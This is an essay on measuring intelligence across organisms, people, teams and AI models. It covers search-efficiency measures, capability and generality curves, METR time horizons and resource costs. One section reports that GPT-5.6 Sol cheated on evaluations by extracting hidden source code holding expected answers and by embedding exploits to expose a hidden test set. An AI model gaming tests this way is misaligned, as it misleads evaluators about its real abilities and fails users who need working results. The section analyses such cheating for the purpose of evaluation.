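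Chis-Ciure and Levin write that K is only as good as its null model, the blind search it uses for comparison. They give the example of a small circuit of 10,000 neurons in the brain, where a blind search could run through the strengths of the connections, the firing rates or the exact sequences of electrical spikes, and each choice would give a different K. They rightly count it as a virtue that researchers using K must make such choices openly, but openness doesn't make the resulting numbers comparable, and they still want to put amoebas, planarians and the vertebrate cortex on one axis. *Cognition spaces* (2026), which Levin co-wrote, instead compares natural, artificial and hybrid systems on organisational and informational dimensions.

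We could repair K by dividing it by the highest K possible on the same problem. Anyone who knows the code would then score 1 on either lock. But someone who needs ten tries would score 2/3 on the small lock and 8/9 on the large one, so the score would still depend on the size of the problem. We would also have to know the least search needed to solve the problem, which nobody knows for growing a barium-tolerant head.

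### Solvers that fail

K uses the average amount of search a solver needs to reach the goal, so the average is infinite if the solver sometimes fails to reach it. If the warehouse robot falls into a pit once in 100 runs and can't get out, its K is minus infinity, however quickly it finishes the other 99. The flatworm calculation avoids this problem by using only the time that successful worms took, though some of the worms that Kapsetaki and colleagues put in barium died.

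A better solution is to set a cost limit, stop any run that reaches it and start again with a fresh copy of the task. If a run succeeds with probability p, then

average cost per success = average cost of a successful run + limit × (1 − p)/p

Suppose the robot succeeds in 80% of runs, at an average cost of 50, and the evaluator stops the other runs at 200. The cost per success is 50 + 200 × 0.2/0.8, or 100, so K is 2.0 instead of 2.3. If the robot failed 20 times out of 20, the evaluator could give only an upper limit on K. At the usual 95% confidence level, the robot's chance of success is below 14%, so K is below about 0.9.

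K also gives no credit for coming close. A robot that carries the parcel to within a metre of the door has failed just as much as one that never moved, because the evaluation only marks which states are goals. This suits tasks like opening a lock, where being one digit off is no use. For an ant colony that brings home 90% of the available sugar, K would leave out most of the result unless the evaluator set several goals and gave a K for each.

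### Adding up stages

According to Chis-Ciure and Levin, the K values of independent stages add up to the K of the whole task, so researchers could work out how much each stage contributes. Their proof assumes that the search-effort ratio for the whole task is the product of the ratios for the stages. Whether that is true depends on when the searcher learns that it has got a stage right.

Suppose someone has narrowed each half of a six-dial code from 1,000 possibilities to ten, which gives a K of 2 for each half. If the lock opens only when all six digits are right, a blind search needs a million tries and this person needs about 100. K is then 4, the sum of the K values for the two halves. If the two halves instead open separate locks on separate doors, a blind search needs 1,000 tries for each door, or 2,000 in total, and the person needs about 20. K is then 2 for the whole task, because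 the tries for the two stages add instead of multiplying.

Many real tasks are more like the two doors. An engineer who repairs one pump and then another can see that the first works before she starts on the second. For such tasks, the evaluator should add up the search each part takes and then take the logarithm of the total.

The flatworm's score also depends on this difference. The published figure assumes that the worm gets no sign of progress until all ten genes are right. If each correct change made the worm a little more tolerant and the worm kept it, the problem would become ten separate searches of 2,700 possibilities each. With 100,000 stem cells trying at once, chance would almost certainly find each change within a single round of division. Ten rounds take 12 or 13 days, less than the 37 the worm needed, so K would be below zero. The truth may well lie between these extremes,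 but nobody has measured how much each gene helps by itself.

### Whether cells and tissues count as intelligent

Chis-Ciure and Levin meant K to help settle a dispute over whether organisms and tissues without brains can be intelligent or have cognition. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of research on slime moulds, argues that it would be strange to reserve the word "cognition" for animals with nervous systems, since all organisms face similar challenges and would benefit from detecting, storing and learning from information. Sceptics reply that an ability's usefulness to an organism is not evidence that the organism has it.

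The philosopher Fred Adams argued in 2018 that researchers stretch words like "learning" and "memory" when they apply them to cells. In his view, cognition requires representations, which are internal states that are about something. These states must be able to be wrong, and they must present their object in a particular way, as "the morning star" and "the evening star" present the same planet differently. A cell can move efficiently up a gradient without such representations.

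Chis-Ciure and Levin answer with another planarian experiment. A drug changes the pattern of voltages across a worm's body but leaves it with one head and normal-looking tissue. When an experimenter cuts the worm, the middle piece grows two heads, and it does so again after later cuts. They argue that the voltage pattern represents the body the worm should build rather than the one it has, and that such a pattern can lead to errors. This is a better candidate for a representation than anything in the amoeba. Still, a thermostat set to 20 degrees in a cold room also stores a target that differs from the current state, and few people would call a thermostat cognitive. The experiment would also support the claim just as well if nobody had calculated K.

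Carrie Figdor, another philosopher, objects that cognitive functions evolved together with the bodies that carry them out, so we can't detach a function from one lineage and ascribe it to another. Chis-Ciure and Levin reply that the constraints, costs and horizons in their problem spaces tie each description to a particular body. They also regard any such description as relative to an observer, who should keep it only if it leads to new discoveries. The first part of the reply would be more convincing if those details had more effect on the two calculations. The amoeba's K, for example, would be the same if its surface had 50 patches instead of 500.

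Ignacio Loy and colleagues made a more empirical objection in 2021. They reviewed experiments on learning by association, the kind Pavlov's dogs showed, and found that researchers had failed to replicate some of the results for bacteria and other single-celled organisms. Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that such experiments are difficult and welcome the correction. But they think there is no sharp line between simple learning and cognition, partly because the same neural circuits can support both.

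K can't fill the gap left by those learning experiments, because a solver can search efficiently without learning anything. *Memoryless chemotaxis with discrete cues* models a cell with perfect sensitivity but no memory or complicated processing, and the cell finds a chemical's source optimally from local information. A marble in a funnel also has a K above zero, because it reaches the hole much sooner than a marble pushed about at random.

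Chis-Ciure and Levin admit that K isn't the same as cognition in Adams's sense, but they challenge sceptics to say what it measures if not cognition. A sceptic can answer that it measures how much more efficient a process is than a blind search. That is useful to know about a solver, but it doesn't identify which kind of process produced that efficiency.

Other tests come closer to that question. *Decision-making without a brain* describes a traditional criterion that an organism is cognitive only if feedback from its own actions changes how it sences the world. It suggests that a slime mould may meet this criterion through the rhythmic contractions that carry information around its body. Chis-Ciure and Levin's own definition of intelligence, which requires solvers to reach the goal despite unforeseen obstacles, suggests another test. An experimenter could put a ridge across the funnel, or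 a barrier across the amoeba's path, and measure K again. The marble would stop at the ridge. An amoeba that backed away and went round the barrier would show some of the flexibility that a single value of K, measured on an open path, can't reveal.

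## Placing solvers on a scale of task difficulty

High jump officials score a jumper by the highest bar she clears, without needing to know how high a random jump would go. Evaluators can score problem-solving in much the same way, by arranging tasks from easy to hard and finding how far up the scale a solver gets. A failure then lowers the solver's success rate at only one level of difficulty, whereas with K, a run that never reaches the goal ruins the whole score.

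Few solvers have as sharp a limit as a jumper, though. An engineer may fix a difficult fault on Monday and miss a simple one on Tuesday. The evaluator therefore has to plot the solver's success rate at every level of difficulty and choose a good way to summarise the curve.

### Capability and generality

In 2021 Hernández-Orallo and several co-authors proposed two numbers for this. Capability is the area under the success curve, and it shows how far up the scale the solver gets. Generality shows how consistently the solver succeeds up to that point. They define it through a third quantity, called spread:

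spread = √(capability × (2 × mean difficulty of solved tasks − capability))

generality = 1 / spread

Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. Solver A solves everything up to 6 and nothing beyond, so its capability, the area under its curve, is 6. The mean difficulty of the tasks it solves is 3, so its spread is √(6 × (6 − 6)), or 0, and its generality is infinite. Solver B solves 60% of the tasks at every level. Its capability is also 6, but the mean difficulty of its solved tasks is 5, which gives a spread of √(6 × (10 − 6)), or 4.9, and a generality of 0.2. Solver C fails everything below 4 and solves everything above it, so it has the same capability but the largest spread possible for that capability.

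Because infinite values are awkward to work with, Hernández-Orallo and his co-authors also use a normalised generality that runs from −1 to 1:

normalised generality = 1 − spread² / (capability × (top of scale − capability))

| Solver | Capability | Mean difficulty of solved tasks | Spread | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, everything up to 6 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| B, 60% at every level | 6 | 5 | 4.9 | 0 |
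| C, everything above 4 | 6 | 7 | 6.9 | −1 |

An employer who knew only the capabilities of these three couldn't choose between them. For a job of difficulty 3, A will succeed, B has a 60% chance and C will fail. For a job of difficulty 8, C is the best choice. A chess program that beats grandmasters but can't play noughts and crosses has a curve like C's.

If two solvers both have perfect generality, the more capable one solves everything the other solves, so no choice of task weights can reverse their ranking. Real solvers' success rates usually fall more gradually as difficulty increases. If the fall follows a cumulative bell curve, the spread equals that bell curve's standard deviation and indicates how wide the range of difficulty is where the solver sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

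Capability differs from an average test score because it gives equal ranges of difficulty equal weight, however many tasks fall within them. Suppose a solver can do every task up to difficulty 5 and none above it. It scores 80% on a test with 80 tasks it can do and 20 it can't, and 20% on a test with 20 it can do and 80 it can't, but its capability is 5 on both.

The area includes credit for guessing. Someone who tosses a coin on two-choice questions gets half of them right at every level, which gives a capability of 5 out of 10. Subtracting the blind baseline's success rate and rescaling removes this credit, so a 75% success rate on two-choice questions counts as (0.75 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 50%.

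Both numbers come from a single solver's results, whereas the g factor describes a whole population. This difference mattered in one of the 2021 studies, in which 496 people tried to collect as many dots as possible in 23 mazes. No single factor accounted for more than about 12% of the variance in their results, so there was little evidence of a g factor. The average normalised generality was also modest, at 0.31. But some individuals were very general, solving nearly every maze up to their own limit of difficulty, while about 13% did worse on the easier mazes than on the harder ones.

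### People, monkeys, rats and programs

The same researchers revisited the letter series from Hernández-Orallo's C-test, using the results of 48 people and adding those of 12 programs. The task in each of the 35 series was to give either the next letter or a missing one. The difficulty ratings reflected both the length and the running time of the program that generated each series. The people had an average normalised generality of 0.45, so ratings made without reference to people predicted fairly well which series they would find hard. More capable people also tended to be more general.

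Most of the programs were less general than the people. Some always gave the same letter and also scored very low on capability. Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions reached capabilities between 11 and 12, a very good result, but they were less general than most people because they solved difficult series that followed this kind of pattern and failed simple ones that didn't. An IQ score hid this weakness in the Perl program, but here it is visible in the solver's own curve.

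Another study reused data from an object-recognition experiment on 1,472 people, five macaques and six neural networks. A distorted picture of an object, such as a zebra, appeared for a tenth of a second, and the viewer then chose between two clear pictures. The more distorted the picture, the higher its difficulty rating. People ranked first on both capability and generality, and the network GoogLeNet v3 ranked second on both. At the easiest levels, only people and macaques always scored above 0.6.

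The two measures were almost the same in this experiment, with a correlation of 0.92 across the eight groups. The researchers suspect the set-up caused this, because the pictures covered only a small range of difficulty. The data also pooled many viewers, which smooths out individual gaps. Since the networks date from 2018 or earlier, the result is weak evidence about current ones.

Rats produced the most puzzling curves. Ten rats had to tell a new smell from those they had already met, with up to 72 to remember. Most did about equally well however many smells they had to remember, which put their normalised generality near zero. Researchers who use this task often assume that a rat has a fixed memory capacity, so that it should do perfectly up to some number of smells and then fail. The rats may be erratic, or the number of smells may not be what makes the task hard for them, and we can't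 tell which from generality alone.

### Where the difficulty ratings come from

A solver can therefore get a low generality score because the evaluator ranked the tasks in the wrong order of difficulty for it. The studies so far based their ratings on properties of the tasks, such as program length or distortion, which has the advantage that the ratings stay the same whoever takes the test. But each kind of task needs its own property, so we can't use these ratings to compare the difficulty of a distorted zebra image with that of a letter series, let alone a broken pump.

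Even for one kind of task, there may be several properties that could measure difficulty. The 2021 study compared 419 programs that sorted 150 iris flowers into three species by the size of their petals and sepals. The most capable program was a neural network when a flower's difficulty depended on how many of the ten flowers most similar to it belonged to another species. When difficulty was instead the number of yes-or-no questions a decision tree needed to classify the flower, the most capable program used a much simpler method that separates the species with straight lines.

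Item response theory, a standard method in test design, instead works out difficulty from the results of many solvers. In its simplest version, every solver has an ability, every task has a difficulty, and

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A solver whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. If its ability is one unit higher, it succeeds 73% of the time, and if two units higher, 88%. A computer looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

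The solvers don't all have to attempt the same tasks, as long as their sets of tasks overlap. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses this overlap to put AI models from different years on one scale. The oldest models were never tested on the newest benchmarks, and the newest models get almost everything right on the oldest benchmarks, but the models in between link the two groups through shared benchmarks.

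The drawback is that the difficulties, like IQ norms, depend on who took the test. Suppose 90 out of 100 people solve a maze and 30 do a long multiplication correctly, so the maze is the easier task. Now add 100 copies of a calculator program that always gets the multiplication right and never solves the maze. The success rate falls to 45% (90 out of 200) for the maze and rises to 65% (130 out of 200) for the multiplication, so the simple model would rate the maze as harder. An evaluator can prevent this by working out the difficulties from one population and keeping them fixed for every later solver. The calculator will then get a low generality score, which means only that the tasks that are hard for it differ from those that are hard for people.

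Even with fixed difficulties, the size of a gap between two abilities is hard to interpret. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI has a scale on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. He accepts that such measures can usually rank models correctly. A correct ranking doesn't show whether a model is good enough for a particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI would expect of an employee.

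Another approach is to rate how much a task demands of whoever attempts it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) introduces 18 scales of demand, including logical reasoning, spatial navigation and knowledge of natural science. According to *Scales++* (2025), the language model GPT-4o rates each task from 0 to 5 on every scale, following a detailed rubric. A puzzle about train timetables might score 4 on logical reasoning, 2 on quantitative reasoning and 0 on social science.

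The evaluator can use these ratings to draw a success curve for each scale, and the curves together give a profile of a solver's abilities. A model that can handle level 4 in reasoning but only level 1 in navigation will probably solve the timetable puzzle but fail to find its way around the station. The profile can therefore help predict results on new tasks much better than a single total can. The ratings also stay the same when new solvers are added.

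The scales depend on human ideas of what is demanding, and on GPT-4o applying the rubrics correctly. An ant colony might get some credit for spatial navigation but none for verbal expression, and no scale covers laying a scent trail. This may be a limit on any such method. According to *Inferential Proximity and Efficient Evaluation of Intelligence* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, an evaluator becomes less accurate as its senses and ways of interpreting the world diverge from the solver's. The preprint also treats success over rising complexity as only a partial ordering, so some pairs of solvers have no ranking. Solvers A and B are one such pair, since A does better on tasks of difficulty 5 and B on tasks of difficulty 9.

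### The time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks, which took them between one second and 16 hours. Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and the researchers fitted a curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it predicts success four times out of five.

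METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that the time a task takes humans strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. The paper suggests this is because models often have the skills for each step but struggle to string many steps together. If so, longer tasks are harder mainly because they have more steps at which a model can go wrong.

On the original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. (A podcast interview with METR's David Rein, AXRP's *47* (2026), rounds the first figure to 4 hours and 50 minutes.) These two numbers are enough to recover the whole curve, which has the form

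odds of success = (50% horizon / task length)^b

where b is the slope. At 27 minutes the odds are 80 to 20, or 4, so (289/27)^b = 4 and b is about 0.585. Each doubling of the task length then cuts the odds by a third. A 16-hour task takes 960 minutes, which gives odds of (289/960)^0.585, or about 0.5. That is a success rate of about one third.

The two horizons contain much the same information as capability and generality. If we measure difficulty in doublings of human time, starting from one second, the area under this curve is about 14.1 doublings, which corresponds to the 50% horizon of 289 minutes. The spread is about 4.5 doublings. Suppose another model had the same 50% horizon but an 80% horizon of 145 minutes. Its spread would be only 1.3 doublings, and it would succeed on 8% of 16-hour tasks instead of 33%. It would be the better choice for one-hour tasks and the worse choice for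 very long ones, so a report that gives only the 50% horizon omits information a buyer needs.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to the emphasis on 50%, pointing out that reliability has been the main problem with these systems and that METR's graph has no figures for 95% or 99% success. Extending the curve for Opus 4.5 would put its 95% horizon at about two minutes, but this estimate relies heavily on the curve's assumed shape, which looks wrong in that region. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both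 are tenfold increases. Because difficulty is nearly flat in this range, a small change in a model's success rate can also move its horizon a long way, and this affects the 27-minute figure for Opus 4.5.

Choosing a logarithmic scale can change how solvers rank. Suppose one solver completes every task of up to an hour and none beyond, while another completes 30% of tasks of every length up to 16 hours. Measured in minutes, their capabilities are 60 and 288, which puts the second far ahead. Measured in doublings above one minute, they are 5.9 and 3.0, which puts the first ahead. Measuring in minutes gives most of the weight to the longest tasks, whereas measuring in doublings gives the step from one minute to two as much weight as the step from eight hours to 16. The 50% horizon avoids this problem because a given curve crosses 50% at the same task length on either scale.

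METR's original tasks have become too short to measure the best models well. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives only a lower bound of 16 hours. METR considers longer estimates from those tasks unreliable, so the tasks can't reliably rank models with horizons above 16 hours.

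METR responded in November 2026 with a larger set of tasks, including much longer and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises press coverage of them. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on work that called for judgment. When METR asked the models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

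### Runs in which the solver cheats

Cheating also made the model GPT-5.6 Sol difficult to measure. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its usual harness. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. It also packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of a hidden test set.

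METR's usual practice is to count such runs as failures. For Sol it also tried the alternatives:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the first figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the last is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

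The figures differ so much because each treats cheating differently. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and three out of six, or 50%, if the evaluator discards the four runs. Discarding them is fair only if the model cheats at random, and it may well cheat most on the tasks it finds hardest. Discarding Sol's cheating runs also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

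METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure is right for measuring what a solver attained, because someone who asks for working software doesn't get it when the model copies an answer key. But a model that cheated might have succeeded within the rules. Counting cheating as failure therefore gives a low estimate of what the solver can do honestly, and counting it as success gives a high one. For Sol, the estimates range from 11 hours to more than 270 hours, before allowing for sampling error or cheating that METR missed.

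Evaluators can narrow the range by stating more clearly which actions are permitted, since METR believes that its prompts and the exact wording of the tasks affect how often models cheat. They should do this before the test, when they decide its purpose, because the purpose determines which actions count as success. For example, if a security firm hires a solver to get past the defences, extracting hidden code is a success.

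### How far human time works as a ruler

Human time has advantages as a measure of difficulty. It puts a ten-second lookup and a two-day programming job in the same unit, which an employer can understand without training in statistics. A task's measured difficulty doesn't change when new AI models come out. Unlike a blind baseline, human time doesn't increase greatly when someone adds useless options to the task.

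But people differ, and METR's times are averages of the human attempts that succeeded. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to see how much this matters. Counting failed human attempts, which suggest that a task is harder than the successful times imply, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The time the horizons take to double changed by less than 10% in every variation. We can therefore trust the comparison between this year's models and last year's more than the claim that a particular model can do five hours of human work.

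Two tasks that take a person equally long can also differ greatly in difficulty for a machine. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's coding agents succeeded on 79% of internal research tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. In October 2026 the estimated success rate was 46% for tasks of two to four hours and 35% for tasks of four to eight. Fitting the kind of curve METR uses to the midpoints of those two ranges gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, whereas the best models had passed 16 hours on METR's original tasks.

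Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data of this kind to argue that METR's benchmark greatly overstates what AI can do in real research. He thinks that tasks a computer can mark are tidier than ordinary work. The gap is large enough to support him on that, even though OpenAI estimated its task lengths while METR timed people directly. The benchmark horizons may still be right for the tasks they cover. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) warned that AI capabilities vary greatly between kinds of task, and looked for separate trends in areas such as self-driving and computer use. A time horizon should therefore always be reported with the kind of work it refers to.

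Measuring difficulty by how long a task takes a person works worst for solvers whose bodies or methods are least like ours. A person can carry 40 grams of sugar across a garden in under a minute. A colony that takes all day to bring in the same amount would be credited with a task of less than a minute, however well it found the route and organised its workers. The measure favours a pocket calculator, which can multiply numbers that would take a person an hour and so would have a very long time horizon on arithmetic alone. In both cases the human time is accurate, but it reflects how well the task suits human hands and brains.

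With a team, the evaluator first has to decide whose hours to count. Suppose one task is to check 100 safety certificates at an hour each, and another is to find a proof that takes one mathematician 100 hours. Both have a difficulty of 100 hours. A team of 100 could check the certificates in an hour, but 100 mathematicians are very unlikely to find the proof that fast, because most of its steps depend on earlier ones. If the evaluator rated tasks by how long a team takes, their difficulty would change with every new member. It is better to keep one skilled person's working time as the scale and count the team's own hours as part of its budget. Tasks that divide easily should also have their own curve, since a large team may have a horizon of years on them but only a few days on tasks that are hard to divide.

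The longest team tasks, such as a moon landing, have no measured human time because nobody could time one person doing them. METR estimates the times for some tasks that none of its human testers completed, and for a vaccine programme or a power station the evaluator would have only estimates. Adding up everyone's timesheets would include meetings, duplicated work and waiting, so a badly run project would appear to have done a harder task than a well-run project that produced the same vaccine.

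## Charging for time, money, members and practice

The hours on a project's timesheets are resources the solver used, as are money, staff and equipment, so they should count against the solver instead of adding to the difficulty of its task. Hanson's objection about wealth and power was that optimization power ignores all of these resources. A billionaire who wants a bridge may get one as reliably as the engineers who know how to build it, and would then score as many bits as they do.

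Yudkowsky replied on 28 October 2008, in *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, that to speak of intelligence we have to divide optimization power by the resources the solver needed, or by the earlier optimization that went into making it. "Cross-domain" rules out solvers that are efficient at only one kind of task, such as chess programs. Natural selection has produced eyes and wings, but took 3.85 billion years. Yudkowsky argues in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* that human engineers with that much time and 10⁴⁴ experiments would make far better things. Muehlhauser kept "optimization power divided by resources used" as a working definition in *What is Intelligence?* (2013), but admitted it was imprecise.

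Giving someone more money than they can use doesn't lower their measured intelligence, as long as the evaluator divides by the money the task needed and not by the money the person has. Someone who can solve a problem for $5 can still solve it for $5 after inheriting a million. This answers one reader's objection that the extra money would make the person stupider.

### Hanson's production function

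Hanson raised a more serious objection, that simply dividing by resources makes little sense. In a blind search, for example, the best of 1,024 random tries scores about 10 bits, or 0.01 bits per try. The best of a million scores about 20 bits, or 0.00002 bits per try. The method is the same, but it appears 500 times less efficient because it ran for longer.

Yudkowsky conceded that dividing bits by resources was naive. He imagined one mind that gets 40 bits from a trillion computing operations and another that gets 80 bits from two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but he thought the second was probably better designed. Doubling the number of tries in the blind search adds only one bit, which supports his view.

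Hanson proposed using a production function, which relates a system's output on a task to its inputs and features. In a repair workshop, the number of pumps fixed in a week might depend on the number of mechanics, test rigs and spare parts. An economist can then calculate how output changes when one input increases and the others stay the same. If a fifth mechanic raises output from 40 pumps to 44, the five mechanics average 8.8 pumps each, but the fifth has added only 4.

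Yudkowsky doubted that this was much less naive, because it still divides extra output by extra input. He also noted that the products of thinking are mostly unique. Two copies of a file are worth about as much as one, so we can't count essays or programs as we count pumps. He thought he might have to settle for a partial ordering, which would rank one solver above another if it did better with the same resources, but would leave many pairs unranked.

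I think Hanson made the stronger argument. With a production function, an evaluator never has to add up different resources, and can see whether a solver would make good use of more of them. A commenter on the essay noted that a mind with ten times the memory might do no better. Unique products are also less of a problem when the task has a rule for success. Every proof is different, for example, but we can still count the theorems a solver proves.

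### When resources should count

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel once defined intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, and someone asked him whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world. Patel (2026) adds in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived by that definition. Patel argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Richard Trevithick, by contrast, was intelligent enough to invent the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty.

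Most of what Stalin achieved required millions of people to carry out his orders, so the solver was the Soviet state. To measure Stalin himself, an evaluator would have to give him the same starting money and staff as everyone else. Any followers he then recruited would count in his favor, because winning people over is an ability too. Similarly, if a solver starts with $100, turns it into $10,000 by trading and spends that on the task, the evaluator should charge it only for the first $100.

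In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) distinguish capability from power and argue that human power comes from using tools, not from raw intelligence. They think people worried about what an AI system might do should pay close attention to the tools and access it has.

For some purposes, the measure should include resources. A government assessing a hostile group has to count the group's money, members and weapons. A customer choosing between two builders wants to know what each can build with the cranes it owns. But a scholarship committee usually wants to leave out what the applicants' parents could afford.

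Barack and Jaegle (2022) argue in *Extended Intelligence* that the ability to perform tasks belongs to an agent together with its context, which includes technology and other people, because performance generally changes when the context does. On this view, no applicant alone has the ability the committee is looking for. The committee can accept this and still compare applicants by giving them all the same tools, though a different set of tools might change the ranking.

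### Why no exchange rate is neutral

Even solvers that finish the same job can use very different mixtures of resources. Suppose that an engineer, a team and a program can each repair the control system of a waterworks:

| Solver | Elapsed time | Labour | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 10 hours | 10 hours | 1 kWh |
| Team of four | 4 hours | 16 hours | 1.6 kWh |
| Program, plus a person to check its work | 6 hours | 1 hour | 50 kWh |

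The energy figures for people assume that a body uses about 100 watts. The team is the fastest, the program needs the least labour and the engineer uses the least energy.

Converting everything into money gives a single figure, but that figure depends on local prices, so it can rank solvers only where those prices apply. With labour at $60 an hour and electricity at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, the program costs $70, the engineer $600 and the team $960. At a polar station where electricity costs $20 per kilowatt-hour, the program costs $1,060, making it the most expensive. In a city that loses $1,000 for every hour without water, the team is the cheapest at $4,960, compared with $6,070 for the program and $10,600 for the engineer.

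Yudkowsky thought that using market prices to value resources only leaves the job to traders, who may do it badly. Prices also can't help us judge how intelligent a whole economy is, because the economy sets them itself. The solver's own choices are also an unreliable guide to what resources are worth. If a program treats one unit of memory as equal to two of processor time, memory may be worth twice as much, or the program may be half as good at using its processor.

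The mathematics benchmark *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) shows how prices can change a score. It tested five AI models on 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Bloom, who keeps a public catalogue of Erdős's problems, picked those he found most interesting and difficult. The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof. They had one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours of working time.

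OpenAI had not yet published prices for one of the models, GPT-6 Astra, so the researchers tracked its spending using the prices of the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's actual prices were about twice as high. The researchers recalculated every cost and excluded one solution that had cost $405 at the actual prices, which reduced Astra's score from three solutions out of 68 to two.

A budget in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, avoids this problem. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a related benchmark that allows a million output tokens per run. But a large model generally needs more computation per token than a small one, so equal token budgets aren't equal in computation or energy.

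Tools are easier to deal with, because the evaluator can run the test with and without them. Adamczewski and Bloom gave their models an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, but they note that such a library had made no difference to accuracy in tests on another set of open conjectures. Charging the models for the library at its market value would have penalised them for something that probably didn't help.

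### Prior knowledge and practice

Knowledge is also a resource, and sometimes the most valuable one. A reader of Yudkowsky's essays imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He could then achieve far more than Einstein, but nobody would call him more intelligent.

François Chollet, who wrote *On the Measure of Intelligence*, built his definition around this problem. He treats intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at new tasks, given what it knew beforehand and how much experience it had. In simplified form, each task contributes

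skill × generalization difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalization difficulty is how much of the solution the solver has to work out beyond what its practice covered. Prior knowledge is how much of the solution was built in, and experience is how much relevant information the solver took in while practising. Suppose two programs both reach a skill of 0.9 on a game with a generalization difficulty of 0.5. The first has prior knowledge of 0.1 and experience of 0.2, so it scores 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.2), or 1.5. The second has prior knowledge of 0.4 and experience of 0.5, so it scores 0.5.

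Chollet defines these quantities through the lengths of the shortest programs, which nobody can calculate in general. Instead, an evaluator can choose a task that is new to every solver and give them all the same amount of practice. Chollet designed his ARC puzzles, the forerunners of ARC-AGI-3, to need only basic knowledge that people learn early in life, such as how objects behave and how to count.

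Learning efficiently differs from being able to attain goals, though. The owner of a broken pump would choose a mechanic who has repaired thousands of pumps over a quick learner who has never seen one, but Chollet's formula would lower the mechanic's score for her experience. Evaluators of goal attainment should treat a solver's existing knowledge as part of the solver, and report how much practice it has had alongside its score.

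It is hard to also charge for everything that produced the solver's knowledge. Suppose a program cost $100 million to train. Training adds ten cents to the cost of each task if the program does a billion tasks, but the full $100 million if it does only one. Most of an ant colony's skill comes from evolution, and if we charge the colony for its ancestors' trial and error, we have to charge people for theirs too.

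### Teams compared with people working alone

Adding members to a team brings more labour and knowledge, but also more chances to succeed. We can find out how much difference the extra chances make by comparing the team with a virtual group, which pools the results of people who worked alone. If each of n people succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

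If each of five people working separately succeeds with probability 0.3, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 0.83. A team of five such people who work together and succeed 70% of the time does far better than any one member, but worse than the five would have done separately.

This comparison is fair if somebody can recognise the right answer among the five, as with a code that opens a lock. Without such a check, the virtual group needs another way to settle on one answer:

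| How the group picks one of its five answers | Chance of being right |
|---|---|
| Somebody recognises a right answer whenever there is one | 83% |
| The most common answer wins, and all the wrong answers differ | 54% |
| Somebody picks an answer at random | 30% |
| A majority decides a yes-or-no question | 16% |

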